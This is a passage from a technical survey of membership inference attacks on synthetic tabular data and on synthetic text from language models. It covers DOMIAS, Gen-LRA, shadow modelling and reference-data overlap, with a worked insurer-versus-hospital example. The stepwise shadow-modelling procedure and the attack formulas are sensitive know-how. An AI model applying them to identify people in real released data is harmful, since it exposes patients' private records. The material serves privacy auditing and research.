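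Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*, asked how much privacy sampling adds when the generator is already private. They studied a linear model simple enough to analyse, with d parameters for each column. The parameters come from a regression on the training data, with random noise added for privacy. To produce a value, the model draws d random inputs, multiplies each by the corresponding parameter and adds up the results.

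An attacker who knows the inputs can learn much more from a few synthetic rows. For any fixed inputs, there are two training sets, differing in one record, for which a single synthetic row leaks as much as all the parameters together. A few rows leak less if the inputs are random and secret. The inputs are positive as often as negative, so the synthetic values average zero whatever the parameters are, and the parameters affect only how widely the values spread. The privacy noise in all d parameters adds to that spread and largely masks the effect of one person's record.

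For a single synthetic value and large d, the estimated privacy loss was about 1/(2d) of the loss from publishing the parameters. Privacy loss here is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far one record can shift the distribution of the output. The estimate grew in proportion to the number of published rows, suggesting that a large enough release would remove the benefit of withholding the parameters.

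The same group later proved that, for this model, some of the benefit remains even with unlimited rows. Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release*, start from what an endless supply of rows would reveal: how widely each column spreads and how the columns vary together. With one column, this comes down to a single number, the sum of the squared parameters. Many different sets of parameters give the same sum, and no number of rows can tell them apart. When one record has only a small effect on the parameters, the ratio of the two losses satisfies approximately

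loss from unlimited rows / loss from the parameters ≤ 2C² / (2C² + d − 3)

Here C is the maximum size of the parameters before noise is added (the square root of their summed squares), measured in standard deviations of the noise. With C = 2 and d = 50, publishing unlimited rows causes at most about 15% of the loss that publishing the parameters would cause. In simulations with small d, the loss levelled off quickly as the number of rows grew.

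The benefit disappears without a limit on C. If the parameters are much larger than the noise, a record that increases them slightly changes the sum of their squares by a lot, and the attacker can detect this change almost as easily as if they could see the parameters themselves.

The hospital cannot use this formula to claim a smaller ε. A generator that copies frequencies gets no such benefit when it releases unlimited rows, because its parameters are the frequencies and the attacker can eventually work them out from the rows. For neural networks trained with differential privacy, Pierquin and colleagues leave the question open. The 2025 result still implies that a publisher who hopes to benefit from withholding the generator should keep the random seed secret too. Researchers often publish the seed so that others can reproduce a computation, but anyone with the seed and the code can recreate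 the random inputs.

### Synthetic text from a language model

For text, withholding the model can weaken attacks much more than it did in the MIDST competition. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) compared an attacker who can query a language model with one who has only its synthetic output. They fine-tuned the openly available model Mistral-7B on about 43,000 film-review excerpts and, separately, on 120,000 news articles. Each fine-tuned model then generated as many new texts as it had been fine-tuned on, from prompts such as a request for a sentence with a positive sentiment.

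The targets were 1,000 test texts called canaries. Each had a 50% chance of being included in the training data, and those included appeared 12 times each. Some were ordinary reviews or articles, and others were passages that a language model had generated to be hard to predict.

The first attacker could see the probability that the trained model assigned to a canary, which is more than query access as defined here allows. The second attacker estimated the canary's probability from counts of neighbouring word pairs in the synthetic text. Both compared their result with the average from four reference models, whose training canaries they knew. The table gives the AUC.

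| Training data | Canaries | Attack on the model | Attack on the synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Ordinary | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Film reviews | Odd | 0.999 | 0.62 |
| News | Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| News | Odd | 0.996 | 0.65 |

The synthetic text leaked information, but much less than the model did. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack on the film-review model identified 97% of the odd canaries, while the attack on its text identified 4%. For ordinary reviews the rates were much closer, at 15% and 10%. An odd canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the text as through the model.

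The attacker had to look for small shifts in how often words occurred together, rather than simply search the text for copied passages. In one test with 50-word canaries, an average of 29.6 of a canary's word pairs occurred somewhere in the synthetic text if the model had trained on that canary, and 28.0 if it had not. Longer sequences from the canaries rarely appeared.

As the canaries became stranger, the attack on the model improved, but beyond a certain point the attack on the text got worse and eventually did no better than guessing. The model had memorised the strange passages but was unlikely to use them when asked for an ordinary film review. The hospital's generator, by contrast, produces the rare disorder at its true frequency, so the most unusual patient is the easiest to find. Whether rarity raises or lowers a person's risk therefore depends on how often the generator outputs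 rare content.

A publisher who tests synthetic text with random strings of words would probably find no leak and might wrongly conclude that the text is safe. Meeus and colleagues suggest canaries with an ordinary opening, which the model is likely to continue, and a strange ending, which it is likely to memorise. With 16 copies of each canary, the AUC for film reviews was 0.76 when the first 30 of 50 words were ordinary, compared with 0.67 for wholly artificial canaries and 0.74 for real reviews. For news, an ordinary opening of 20 words gave the best result, an AUC of 0.72, but an ordinary opening of 10 words did worse than having no ordinary opening.

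Both attackers knew the training procedure and all the private data except the canaries. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers rarely know this much and intend the method as a worst-case test. An attacker with only the text would probably do worse than the table suggests.

### Repeated releases

The effect of a second file depends on whether it comes from the same fitted generator. If it does, the attacker only gains more rows. Statisticians often publish several synthetic copies of a dataset to show researchers how much a result varies between them. Five copies of 1,000 rows from one generator are equivalent to a single release of 5,000 rows, which raises the chance that the rare disorder appears from 63% to 99.3%.

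Fitting a new generator to the same records can raise the cap on what an attacker can learn. Suppose 40 other patients share the target's diagnosis, so the true count is 41 with the target and 40 without. A private generator with ε = 1 might add noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8 to this count. Even with unlimited rows, the attacker learns only the noisy count, and the target changes it by about a third of a standard deviation. If the hospital refits the generator 50 times with fresh noise, the attacker can average the 50 noisy counts. The average has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the same difference is now 2.5 standard deviations. The combined ε of the 50 fits is 50.

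Refitting can also help an attacker when the generator has no privacy guarantee. Neural networks usually start training from random values, so each fit differs partly by chance. The effect of the target's record tends to recur across fits, so comparing several makes it easier to separate from the random differences.

Publishing a new file after a small change to the training data creates another risk. Suppose the patient with the rare disorder asks the hospital to remove her record, and the hospital fits a new generator and replaces the old file. Anyone who kept the old file can compare the two. If the disorder appears five times in the old 5,000 rows and never in the new 5,000, her record has very probably been removed, which helps reveal that she was in the original data. If her record were still in the training data, the chance of seeing no cases would be only 0.7%.

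A hospital that expects demand for more rows can avoid refitting by drawing one large file from a single generator and publishing it in parts. It should test the privacy of the whole file before it publishes the first part, since an attacker can wait and combine all the parts.

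## What reference data from the same population gives an attacker

An attacker who studies the published file has to work out whether a pattern comes from the target's record or would have appeared anyway. Real records from the same population help. For example, the insurer has 10,000 patient records from the hospital's region. Even if none of them belong to the hospital's 1,000 training patients, the insurer can compare the published file with them to see which kinds of patient are too common in the file. If it also has algorithm access, it can use those records to practise the attack.

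### Why a cluster of similar rows proves little

Suppose the insurer wants to know about two people who both had heart failure. Anna is 72 and spent five days in hospital, while Ben is 31 and spent 60 days there. In the published file, 12 of the 1,000 rows resemble Anna's record and four resemble Ben's. An attacker with only the file would suspect Anna first. Several early attacks worked this way, scoring a target by the number of synthetic rows nearby or by the distance to the nearest one.

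The insurer's own records support the opposite conclusion. Of its 10,000 patients, 120 resemble Anna (1.2%) and 10 resemble Ben (0.1%). A generator trained without either of their records would still produce about 12 rows like Anna's and one like Ben's. Anna's 12 rows are therefore no evidence that her record was in the training data. Four rows like Ben's, however, would appear by chance only about 2% of the time.

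DOMIAS, the attack by van Breugel and colleagues, turns this comparison into a score:

score(x) = p_G(x) / p_R(x)

Here p_G(x) is the density of the generator's output at record x, which is the probability of a small region around x divided by the region's size. The density for the real population is p_R(x). The attacker estimates p_G(x) from the synthetic rows and p_R(x) from the reference data. Anna's score is 1.2% / 1.2% = 1, and Ben's is 0.4% / 0.1% = 4.

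A simple model of overfitting shows why membership raises the score, mostly for unusual people. Suppose half of the synthetic rows are fresh draws from the population and the other half are slightly altered copies of random training records. The 500 copies are spread over 1,000 patients, so each patient adds half a row on average. If Anna is in the training data, the expected number of rows like hers rises from 12 to 12.5, and her expected score from 1 to 1.04. For Ben, both figures rise from 1 to 1.5. The generator copies both patients equally often, but the copies raise the score noticeably only where real patients are scarce. An attack that looks only for high density will never pick out someone in a sparse region, so it makes people like Ben look safe.

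Plain density also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose 6% of synthetic patients stay one to two days and 12% stay 10 to 20 days. Measured in days, the density is 6% per day in the first range and 1.2% per day in the second, so short stays look more suspicious. On a logarithmic scale where each doubling counts as one unit, both ranges are one unit wide, so the densities are 6% and 12% per unit and long stays look more suspicious.

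The ratio does not have this problem. If the real shares are 6% and 8%, the scores are 1 and 1.5 on either scale, because the width of the range appears in both densities and cancels. In general, when an invertible transformation g replaces x with g(x), every density at that point is divided by the same stretching factor |g′(x)|:

(p_G(x) / |g′(x)|) / (p_R(x) / |g′(x)|) = p_G(x) / p_R(x)

With several columns, the Jacobian determinant replaces g′(x). The result applies to the true densities. An attacker has only estimates, which smooth the data over some chosen distance, so the choice of scale can still affect a real attack.

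The attacker also needs a threshold for the score. Van Breugel and colleagues suggest the median score among the candidates, which labels half of them as members. That suits a test in which half of the candidates are members, but a real attacker usually doesn't know what share are members and can't learn it from reference data.

### The same comparison in genetics

Geneticists made this kind of comparison long before anyone applied it to synthetic tables. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, wanted to know whether one person's DNA was part of a mixture from many people. They used hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where people commonly differ. Everyone has two copies of each position, so the frequency Y of a given variant in one person is 0, 0.5 or 1. At each position they compared Y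 with the variant's frequency in the mixture, M, and in a reference population, Pop:

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

D is positive if the person is closer to the mixture than to the population. Suppose 30% of copies in the population have the variant and the person has it twice. Adding this person to a mixture of 200 people raises the expected frequency from 30% to 30.35%. Chance alone makes the frequency in a group of 200 people differ from the population's by about 2.3 percentage points, so a single position is almost useless. But the frequency at every position shifts slightly towards the person's, and these shifts add up over 500,000 positions. Homer and colleagues detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture.

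Medical studies often published such frequencies for their patients as harmless summaries. *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* recounts that the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust restricted access to these frequencies after the result came out.

Sankararaman and colleagues extended the analysis in 2009. According to a summary by Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, they showed that the risk grows with the number of published frequencies and falls with the number of people in the study. The most powerful test in this setting is a likelihood ratio. *Differentially private genome data dissemination through top-down specialization* gives it as

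L = Σ [ x_j · log(p̂_j / p_j) + (1 − x_j) · log((1 − p̂_j) / (1 − p_j)) ]

where x_j is 1 if the person has the rarer variant at position j and 0 otherwise, p̂_j is its frequency in the pool, and p_j is its frequency in the population. If the positions are independent, L is the logarithm of the person's probability under the pool's frequencies divided by their probability under the population's. DOMIAS computes the same kind of ratio for a synthetic table.

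The genetic method of Homer and colleagues needed a reference population with the same ancestry as the mixture. Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009), in *Needles in the Haystack*, found that the scores of people outside the mixture depend heavily on such assumptions, which makes it hard to set an accurate threshold. Bruce Weir notes in *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* that the person may belong to the pool, the reference sample or neither. Someone from neither group can be closer to one of them for reasons unrelated to membership.

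### How well the density ratio works

Van Breugel and colleagues first tested DOMIAS on the California housing data, a table of 20,640 records with eight numerical columns. The attacker had 10,000 synthetic rows and 10,000 reference records. DOMIAS had a higher AUC than five earlier attacks at every training set size and training length tested. All the attacks did better when the generator had few training records or trained for longer, since both encourage overfitting. With many training records, every attack's AUC fell almost to 0.5.

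Two of the five earlier attacks also used reference data, so the researchers looked for the source of the improvement by running their attack with and without dividing by the reference density, p_R, and with two ways of estimating densities. The division accounted for most of the gain. A neural-network estimator helped further when the attacker had plenty of data. With little data, a simpler kernel estimate worked better, especially for p_R. For someone like Ben, p_R is close to zero, so a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. If the insurer had only 100 reference records, it would have a 90% chance of finding nobody like Ben. The attack still worked better with a small reference set than with none.

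The second dataset contained about 40,000 heart-failure patients with 35 variables each. Patients who took angiotensin II receptor blockers, a type of blood-pressure drug, formed a cluster apart from the rest. DOMIAS was significantly more accurate for these patients than for the others, while most of the other attacks made this group look safer than average.

When van Breugel and colleagues looked only at the fifth of heart-failure patients with the highest DOMIAS scores, 86% of them were in the training data. The corresponding figure for the other attacks was between 51% and 75%, and random guessing would have given 50%. This result matters more for a publisher than the average AUC, because an attacker such as an insurer or a blackmailer can ignore the uncertain cases.

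However, the attacker in the housing experiments had an unusually large reference set, 20 times the size of the training set when there were 500 training records. Van Breugel and colleagues argue that a cautious publisher should assume the attacker has enough reference data to estimate the population accurately. That is reasonable for census-type variables, which governments publish in bulk. It is less reasonable for a rare disease, because the hospital may hold most of the records that exist.

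### Gen-LRA

*Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2025) describes a newer attack, the Generative Likelihood Ratio Attack (Gen-LRA). It tests whether adding the target to the reference data makes the nearby synthetic rows easier to explain, rather than measuring how common synthetic rows are around the target.

The attack uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve K on every reference record and averages the curves. With N reference records, call the estimated density at a synthetic row s p_ref(s). Adding the target x contributes one more curve:

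p_new(s) = (N · p_ref(s) + K(s − x)) / (N + 1)

The attacker computes log(p_new(s) / p_ref(s)) for each of the ten synthetic rows nearest to the target and adds up the results. For large N, each term is approximately

(K(s − x) / p_ref(s) − 1) / (N + 1)

A synthetic row therefore has a large weight if it is close to the target (K is large) and in a region where real people are rare (p_ref is small).

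Ward and colleagues argue that DOMIAS tests the wrong hypothesis, because it measures whether the target lies in an overpopulated region rather than whether the target's record influenced the file. Judging by the formulas, DOMIAS and Gen-LRA seem to differ less than this implies. If DOMIAS uses kernel estimates, as Gen-LRA does, its score for a target x is proportional to the sum of K(s − x) / p_ref(x) over all synthetic rows s. Both attacks add up nearby synthetic rows and discount them by how common such records are. DOMIAS applies one discount, measured at the target, so an error there distorts the whole score. Gen-LRA measures a separate discount at each neighbouring row and ignores rows further away.

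This difference can still matter in practice. In a simulation with 40 variables, Ward and colleagues made half of the synthetic rows noisy copies of training records and varied the noise. When the copies were nearly exact, DOMIAS, a simple distance attack and Gen-LRA with one neighbour all reached an AUC of about 0.69. With noise between roughly 0.7 and 1.5 standard deviations, DOMIAS and the distance attack lost most of their power. Gen-LRA with ten neighbours performed best in this range because the evidence was spread across several rows near the target. With more noise, every attack failed. The simulation uses the same model of overfitting as the theory behind Gen-LRA, so it shows when the attack can work, but not how often real generators overfit this way.

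The attack performed worse with the neural-network estimator that had helped DOMIAS than with the kernel estimate. The best AUCs fell from over 0.65 to about 0.56. A neural network gives a slightly different result each time it trains, and these random differences can hide the effect of adding one person.

### Practising on reference data

Shadow modelling, unlike comparison, requires access to the algorithm. The attacker also needs to know or guess the number of training records, but can count the synthetic rows in the file.

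1. The insurer draws 999 of its own records at random. It repeats this until it has, say, 4,000 practice training sets.
2. It adds Ben's record to half of the sets and a random other record to the rest, so every set has 1,000 records.
3. It runs the hospital's algorithm on each set and draws 1,000 synthetic rows from each resulting generator. It labels each file "in" or "out".
4. It reduces each file to a list of numbers, such as the average length of stay or the number of rows with Ben's age band and diagnosis.
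5. It trains a classifier to predict the label from these numbers.
6. It computes the same numbers for the hospital's published file and asks the classifier for a verdict.

The strength of the attack depends largely on which numbers are chosen in step 4. Stadler and colleagues tried simple summary statistics, the frequency of each value in each column, and the correlations between columns. The TAPAS toolbox, by Houssiau and colleagues, counts how many synthetic rows match the target on each of many subsets of the columns. If the generator preserves such a count, the count is one higher on average when the target is in the training data. The hospital's six columns have 63 possible subsets. A table with 17 columns has over 130,000, and Meeus and colleagues used 100,000 of them for each target.

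Practice gives the attacker two things that a density ratio cannot. The classifier learns which traces this algorithm leaves, including ones that nobody would think to look for. The practice files are also labeled, so the attacker can measure how often each kind of guess is right and use that to choose a threshold. These success rates assume a base rate of 50%, as in the membership game.

### Who is exposed

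Stadler and colleagues ran this attack on records of hospital stays in Texas and on Adult, a US census dataset about incomes. Each training set and each synthetic file had 1,000 records. The attacker had a reference set of 10,000 records and trained ten shadow models. The reference set could overlap with the training data, but the attack does not use the overlap. The researchers attacked ten people in each dataset, five chosen at random and five chosen for their rare or extreme values. In the Texas data, the five outliers included patients with very high hospital charges and patients with an unusually high risk of dying.

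Privacy gain is one minus the attacker's advantage. With three generators that had no formal privacy protection, the randomly chosen people had a gain close to 1, so the attacker learned almost nothing about them. With the same generators, four of the five Texas outliers had an average gain below 0.8 when the attacker used simple summary statistics. One of them had a gain below 0.005 with CTGAN, a neural-network generator. The attacker was right about this person almost every time, and publishing synthetic data protected them hardly better than publishing the real records.

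It was hard to predict who would be exposed. Against CTGAN, the attack left three of the Texas outliers with a gain below 0.3, but it was much weaker against a generator that samples every column independently. On the census data, that simpler generator's least protected outlier had a gain of 0.64 when the attacker used summary statistics. When the attacker used correlations instead, the lowest gain fell below 0.32 and belonged to a different person, so a publisher who had tested only with summary statistics would have misidentified the most exposed record.

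Ten hand-picked targets cannot show how many people in a dataset are at risk, and testing everyone is expensive. Meeus and colleagues needed between 1.5 and 6 hours of computing for each target, or up to 250 days for a dataset of 1,000 records. They therefore looked for a cheap way to find the most exposed people before running any attack. Their vulnerability score is the average distance from a person's record to the five most similar records:

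V(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅) / 5

The distance takes all columns into account, which is an advantage over two other selection methods. Stadler and colleagues look for an extreme value in a single column, and Houssiau and colleagues multiply the frequencies of a person's values as if the columns were independent. A 30-year-old with dementia has a common age and, in a hospital, a common diagnosis, but the combination is rare, and the distance to other patients captures this.

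To compare the methods, each was used to choose ten targets, and every target was attacked using 4,000 practice files. The attacker's reference data were separate from the pool that supplied the training sets. The table gives the average AUC for two datasets and two generators, synthpop and BayNet, which models the links between columns as a network.

| How the targets were chosen | UK census, synthpop | UK census, BayNet | Adult, synthpop | Adult, BayNet |
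|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Rare value in one column | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Low product of frequencies | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Far from the nearest records | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The choice of targets changed the result at least as much as a better attack usually does. For census data from BayNet, a tester would report an AUC of 0.54 for people picked at random, and might call the file safe, but would report 0.86 for isolated people. The number of neighbours used in the score hardly mattered, since anything from one to 50 selected almost the same people.

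In light of the first row, Stadler and colleagues' finding that random targets are almost fully protected may hold only for a weak attack. The attack in that row reached an AUC of 0.73 against synthpop, which is far from complete protection, and its targets were ordinary people from the census. The generators were partly different, but the attack also took more effort. It used thousands of practice files instead of ten shadow models, and counts tailored to each target instead of general statistics.

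Deleting the most isolated records before fitting the generator could put other records at risk. Meeus and colleagues caution that, in earlier research on other kinds of model, deleting the most vulnerable records made some of the remaining ones more vulnerable. They leave open whether this happens with synthetic data, but it seems likely for a patient whose only close neighbour is another unusual patient.

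### Which attacks win

Researchers generally regard shadow modelling as the strongest approach. Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), in *ReMIA*, call it the state of the art but note that nobody had compared DOMIAS with it directly. Golob and colleagues' experiments are a partial exception, because TAPAS did better than DOMIAS against two of their three private generators, though the attacker's reference data included the training records.

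Testing a generator with shadow models also takes a lot of data. For the census experiments above, Meeus and colleagues drew on 75,000 records to test training sets of 1,000. Few publishers could do this with their own data. A hospital with only 1,000 patients must take the simulated attacker's reference data from those patients, and each record it sets aside is one fewer for the generator. Scassola and colleagues propose a test that avoids this problem. The publisher fits two generators to two different parts of its data, trains a classifier to tell the two synthetic files apart, and checks whether it can also tell which part a real record came from. The test needs only two fits and no outside data. But the simulated attacker knows that each record is in one of the two parts, which no real attacker would know, so the result measures leakage and doesn't predict the success of a real attack.

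Large comparisons have found no consistently best attack among those that do not need the algorithm. Three of these comparisons, all from the same research group, each covered nine generators and gave the attacker a reference set of about a tenth of the available data. This is much closer to what a real attacker might have than the 10,000 records in the housing experiment.

Ward, Wang and Cheng tested Gen-LRA and eight other attacks on 1,525 synthetic files made from 35 datasets. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC in 38.6% of cases, and the next best attack in 16%. In the *Synth-MIA* benchmark, which used 48 datasets, Ward and colleagues also found that Gen-LRA came first most often, but in only 25.4% of cases. The three attacks with the best average ranks in that benchmark all used reference data. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues,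 2025) used 57 datasets and a slightly different set of generators. The Data Plagiarism Index (DPI) came first most often, in 16.2% of cases. DPI takes the records nearest to the target and counts how many are synthetic and how many come from the reference data. Gen-LRA had the fifth-best average rank among the eight individual attacks, behind one that measures only the distance to the nearest synthetic row and uses no reference data.

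Reference data usually help, but they don't guarantee a better attack. The best attack depends on how the generator overfits. Some generators, such as the language model RealTabFormer, produce near-copies, which a distance measure finds easily. RealTabFormer accounted for 42 of the 100 highest AUCs in the Gen-LRA comparison. *When Tables Leak* (2025) points out that language-model generators write each row as text before converting it into a table, and the text can leave traces that attacks on the table's values miss.

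The differences between attacks were also small. Even in the 100 files where each measure showed the most leakage, Gen-LRA's average AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.58 for the distance attack and 0.55 for DOMIAS. Chance must have decided many of the first places.

Chance can also inflate the result if a publisher follows the *Synth-MIA* recommendation to run every available attack and report the highest score. Splitting a dataset of 1,000 records as that benchmark does gives a test with 800 members and 100 non-members. On this test, an attack that detects nothing will have an AUC of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. If a publisher runs a dozen such attacks and their errors are independent, the highest AUC will average about 0.55. In the benchmark, the average highest AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.59 across the nine generators. For small datasets, some of this apparent leakage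 may be noise, which could also partly explain why the benchmark found that small training sets leak more. A publisher can guard against this by choosing the best attack on one set of records and measuring its success on another.

A real attacker has no labels, so they cannot tell which attack worked best. Ward, Yang and colleagues suggest combining several attacks. On one example dataset, many pairs of attacks disagreed on 20% to 40% of the records, suggesting they pick up different traces. A majority vote among the attacks had an average AUC rank of 3.7, compared with 5.5 for DPI, the best individual attack. The vote came first in only 9% of cases, slightly less often than DPI, but it rarely did badly. In over 90% of cases, a randomly chosen combination beat a randomly chosen individual attack. The benefit of adding attacks levelled off after about ten. A publisher should therefore expect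 a competent attacker to do about as well as a good combination, which may be worse than the best result in the publisher's own test.

### What the reference data leave out

Disjoint reference data describe the population, and shadow modelling shows what the algorithm does with a typical sample from it. The attacker still doesn't know who else is in this particular training set. As with the 97-year-old patient, other people can leave the same traces as the target, which caps the attacker's advantage even with unlimited rows.

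The cap on the attacker's advantage is much lower for Ben and Anna. Suppose the generator reproduces exactly how many training patients resemble Ben, but no finer detail, and the attacker knows the population perfectly. About one patient in 1,000 resembles Ben, so the training data contains an average of one such patient without him and two with him. The actual count varies enough around these averages that the two cases overlap heavily, which limits the attacker's advantage to at most 0.37. For Anna, who resembles 1.2% of patients, the limit is 0.11.

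A larger reference set cannot raise these limits, because the calculation already assumes that the attacker knows the population perfectly. But an attacker who knew the other 999 training patients could subtract them from the count and be certain about both Ben and Anna.

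## Reference data that contains some of the training records

So far, we have assumed that the insurer's 10,000 records include none of the hospital's 1,000 training patients. In practice, some people will probably be in both files. If the region has 100,000 inhabitants and each file is an independent random sample of them, about 100 people will be in both. This overlap can help or hinder the attacker, depending mostly on whether the attacker can tell which records are shared.

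### Kinds of overlap

The 100 people who appear in both datasets make up 10% of the training data but only 1% of the insurer's file. The first percentage limits how much the insurer could know about the training set. The second, written α from here on, shows how far the insurer's file departs from a plain sample of the population. A very large reference set can contain every training record and still have a small α.

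| Kind | What the attacker holds | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint reference data | No training records | Patients of another hospital, after removing anyone who attended both |
| Chance overlap | A few training records, because both files sample the same finite population | The insurer's customers |
| Unlabelled overlap | Training records mixed with others, without knowing which are which | A leaked register of 10,000 patients, from which the hospital drew its 1,000 |
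| Labelled overlap | Training records that the attacker knows to be training records | A clinic that supplied 250 of the 1,000 records |
| All-but-one knowledge | Every training record except the target's | Someone who has the other 999 records |

Chance overlap is also usually unlabelled, but it is small. It occurs because even independent samples can share records. Van Breugel and colleagues assume that the attacker's reference set is an independent sample from the population's distribution. Two such samples would never share a person if the population were infinite, but they do in a region of 100,000 people.

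A tester who wants disjoint data therefore has to remove all the people who appear in both datasets, since removing only the shared rows may not be enough. Zhumagambetov and colleagues trained generators on 21,057 intensive-care stays from 16,320 patients, many of whom had more than one stay. They split their data by patient. A split by stay could have put a person's first stay in the training data and the second in the attacker's reference data.

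Many papers do not specify whether the reference data includes training records. Stadler and colleagues write that the reference data "may or may not overlap" with the training data. Zhumagambetov and colleagues define it in the same way, but their test protocol requires the two sets to be disjoint, so their results do not show the effect of an overlap. Scassola and colleagues describe the usual attacker as holding data from the same distribution as the training data, which may or may not include training records.

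A single paper can use one term both for reference data that contains the training records and for reference data kept separate from them. Houssiau and colleagues define "auxiliary" knowledge as knowing a larger dataset of which the training data are a random subset, so the attacker holds every training record without knowing which ones they are. In one of their experiments, however, they split a census file in half, gave one half to the attacker and drew the training sets from the other.

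Whether the reference set contains the target's record is a separate question. In membership inference the attacker always knows that record, but may have learned it from another source, as a journalist might from a politician's public statements. A copy in the reference set can undermine shadow modelling by putting the target in practice sets meant to exclude it. If the insurer draws practice sets of 1,000 from 10,000 records that include Ben's, about 10% of the sets meant to exclude his record will contain it. The insurer can avoid this by deleting Ben's record from the pool before drawing the sets.

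In some threat models, the attacker's only aim is to learn which of the reference records are in the training data. *SYNQP* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing synthetic health data, assumes an attacker of this kind who has records of real people. Someone who obtained the hospital's full register would be in this position, because they would already know the diagnoses but not which patients were among the 1,000 chosen.

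### How unlabelled overlap can weaken a comparison

DOMIAS and similar attacks use reference data to estimate how common a given record is among real people. If the reference data include training records, they will also be unusually dense near those records, which hides part of the excess density that the attacker is looking for in the synthetic data.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let p be the density of the population at some point and q the density of the training records there, smoothed over a small distance. As in the earlier model of overfitting, some synthetic rows are slightly altered training records, here a share λ, and the rest are fresh draws from the population. A share α of the reference records are training records. The attacker's score is then

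score = ((1 − λ)p + λq) / ((1 − α)p + αq)

Suppose λ is 0.2, a member has ten times as many training records nearby as expected from the population (q = 10p), and a non-member has none (q = 0).

| Share of reference records that are training records (α) | Member's score | Non-member's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.47 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.6 |

At α = 0.2, the reference data contain exactly as much of the training set as the synthetic file does. The two densities are equal everywhere, so the attacker learns nothing. At α = 0.5, members score lower than non-members, so an attacker who treats high scores as a sign of membership will pick non-members. A tester who finds an AUC well below 0.5 should therefore check whether the reference data contain training records.

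With perfect density estimates, a small overlap would not change the attacker's ranking. The score rises with q/p whenever λ is greater than α, so members still rank highest at α = 0.1. But the member's score is then only 1.7 times the non-member's, compared with 3.5 times when the data are disjoint, and errors in real estimates can easily hide the smaller gap. Using a random part of the reference data would not help, because α would stay about the same.

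These numbers are illustrative, not measured. They are based on the assumptions that the densities are exact, both files are smoothed equally, the shared records are typical of the training data, and the other reference records are a fresh sample from the population. They also depend on the member's record being among the shared ones and the non-member's record not being in the reference set.

The last assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the member is an isolated person like Ben, whose own record accounts for the whole excess, so the other training records are only as dense there as the population. If the overlap leaves out his record, the reference density is p and his score stays at 2.8 for every α. An attacker can get the same result by deleting the target's record from the reference set, but not when the excess comes from other members who resemble the target, such as relatives in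 the same household.

If the reference set contains every candidate, member or not, each candidate's own record raises the reference density around it. For isolated people at α = 0.1, a member's score is again 1.47, but a non-member's falls to 0.44. The member's score is still more than three times as high, so the overlap weakens the attack only slightly.

That is roughly the situation in SNAKE, a 2023 contest to attack differentially private synthetic data. Andrey and colleagues recreated it 50 times. They took a demographic file of about 201,000 people and picked 100 of its 812 households with at least five members. They put half of these households in the training data and added other people at random until it had 10,000 records. The attacker received the entire file of 201,000, so α was about 5%.

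Golob and colleagues, who won the contest, gave their attacker the same file in most of their own experiments. With 1,000 training records, α was only 0.5%. The file included all the targets, both members and non-members, so the overlap probably did little to weaken the comparison attacks. It may also have helped them, because an attacker with a complete list of the population can see who else could have produced a given pattern in the synthetic data.

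An overlap can distort a publisher's own privacy measure in the same way. Hu and colleagues calculate how often training records match synthetic rows and subtract how often they match a reference sample. Matches count for less when several records share the same values. Their case study simulated 10,000 people, used 7,000 for training and held back 3,000. The neural-network generator TVAE scored about 0.009 for exact matches.

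If a reference sample contained 1% of the training records, those records would match themselves and could increase the amount subtracted by as much as 0.01, which would be enough to make TVAE's score negative. Hu and colleagues interpret a negative score as a sign that the generator has learned too little from its training data, so a careless choice of reference sample could make a leaking generator look undertrained. Guépin and colleagues describe a related "double counting" problem for attackers who use the synthetic file as reference data.

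### What labelled overlap adds

An attacker who knows which reference records are also training records can remove them. The remaining reference set is disjoint from the training data, and the member's score in the example returns to 2.8. The attacker can then use the known training records in other ways.

The attacker can use the known training records to help choose a score threshold, which disjoint data cannot determine. With 100 known members and 100 known non-members, the attacker can count how many of each group exceed any given score, and so estimate the true and false positive rates to within about five percentage points. These estimates may still be wrong for the target if the known members differ from the rest, as the patients of one clinic might.

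Knowing some training records also reduces the attacker's uncertainty about who else is in the training data. Suppose 10% of people have diabetes, the target has diabetes, and the generator exactly reproduces the frequency of diabetes in the training data. With 1,000 training records and 1,000 synthetic rows, the target's record adds one to the expected number of synthetic patients with diabetes. That number also varies because the generator draws rows at random and the attacker does not know how many other training patients have diabetes.

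If the attacker knows k of the other 999 records, each unknown one contributes a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Expressed per 1,000 rows, the standard deviation of the count is

noise = √( 0.09 × (999 − k) + 0.09 × 1,000² / m )

The first term covers the unknown patients and the second covers the random draw of m rows.

| Other training records known | Noise with 1,000 synthetic rows | Noise with 10,000 synthetic rows |
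|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4 | 9.9 |
| 500 | 11.6 | 7.3 |
| 900 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| 999 | 9.5 | 3.0 |

With 1,000 rows, knowing every training record except the target's reduces the noise by less than a third, to 9.5. What remains is sampling noise, which overlap between the reference and training data can't remove. The target's contribution of one is tiny by comparison, and the best advantage from this single trait rises only from about 0.03 to 0.04.

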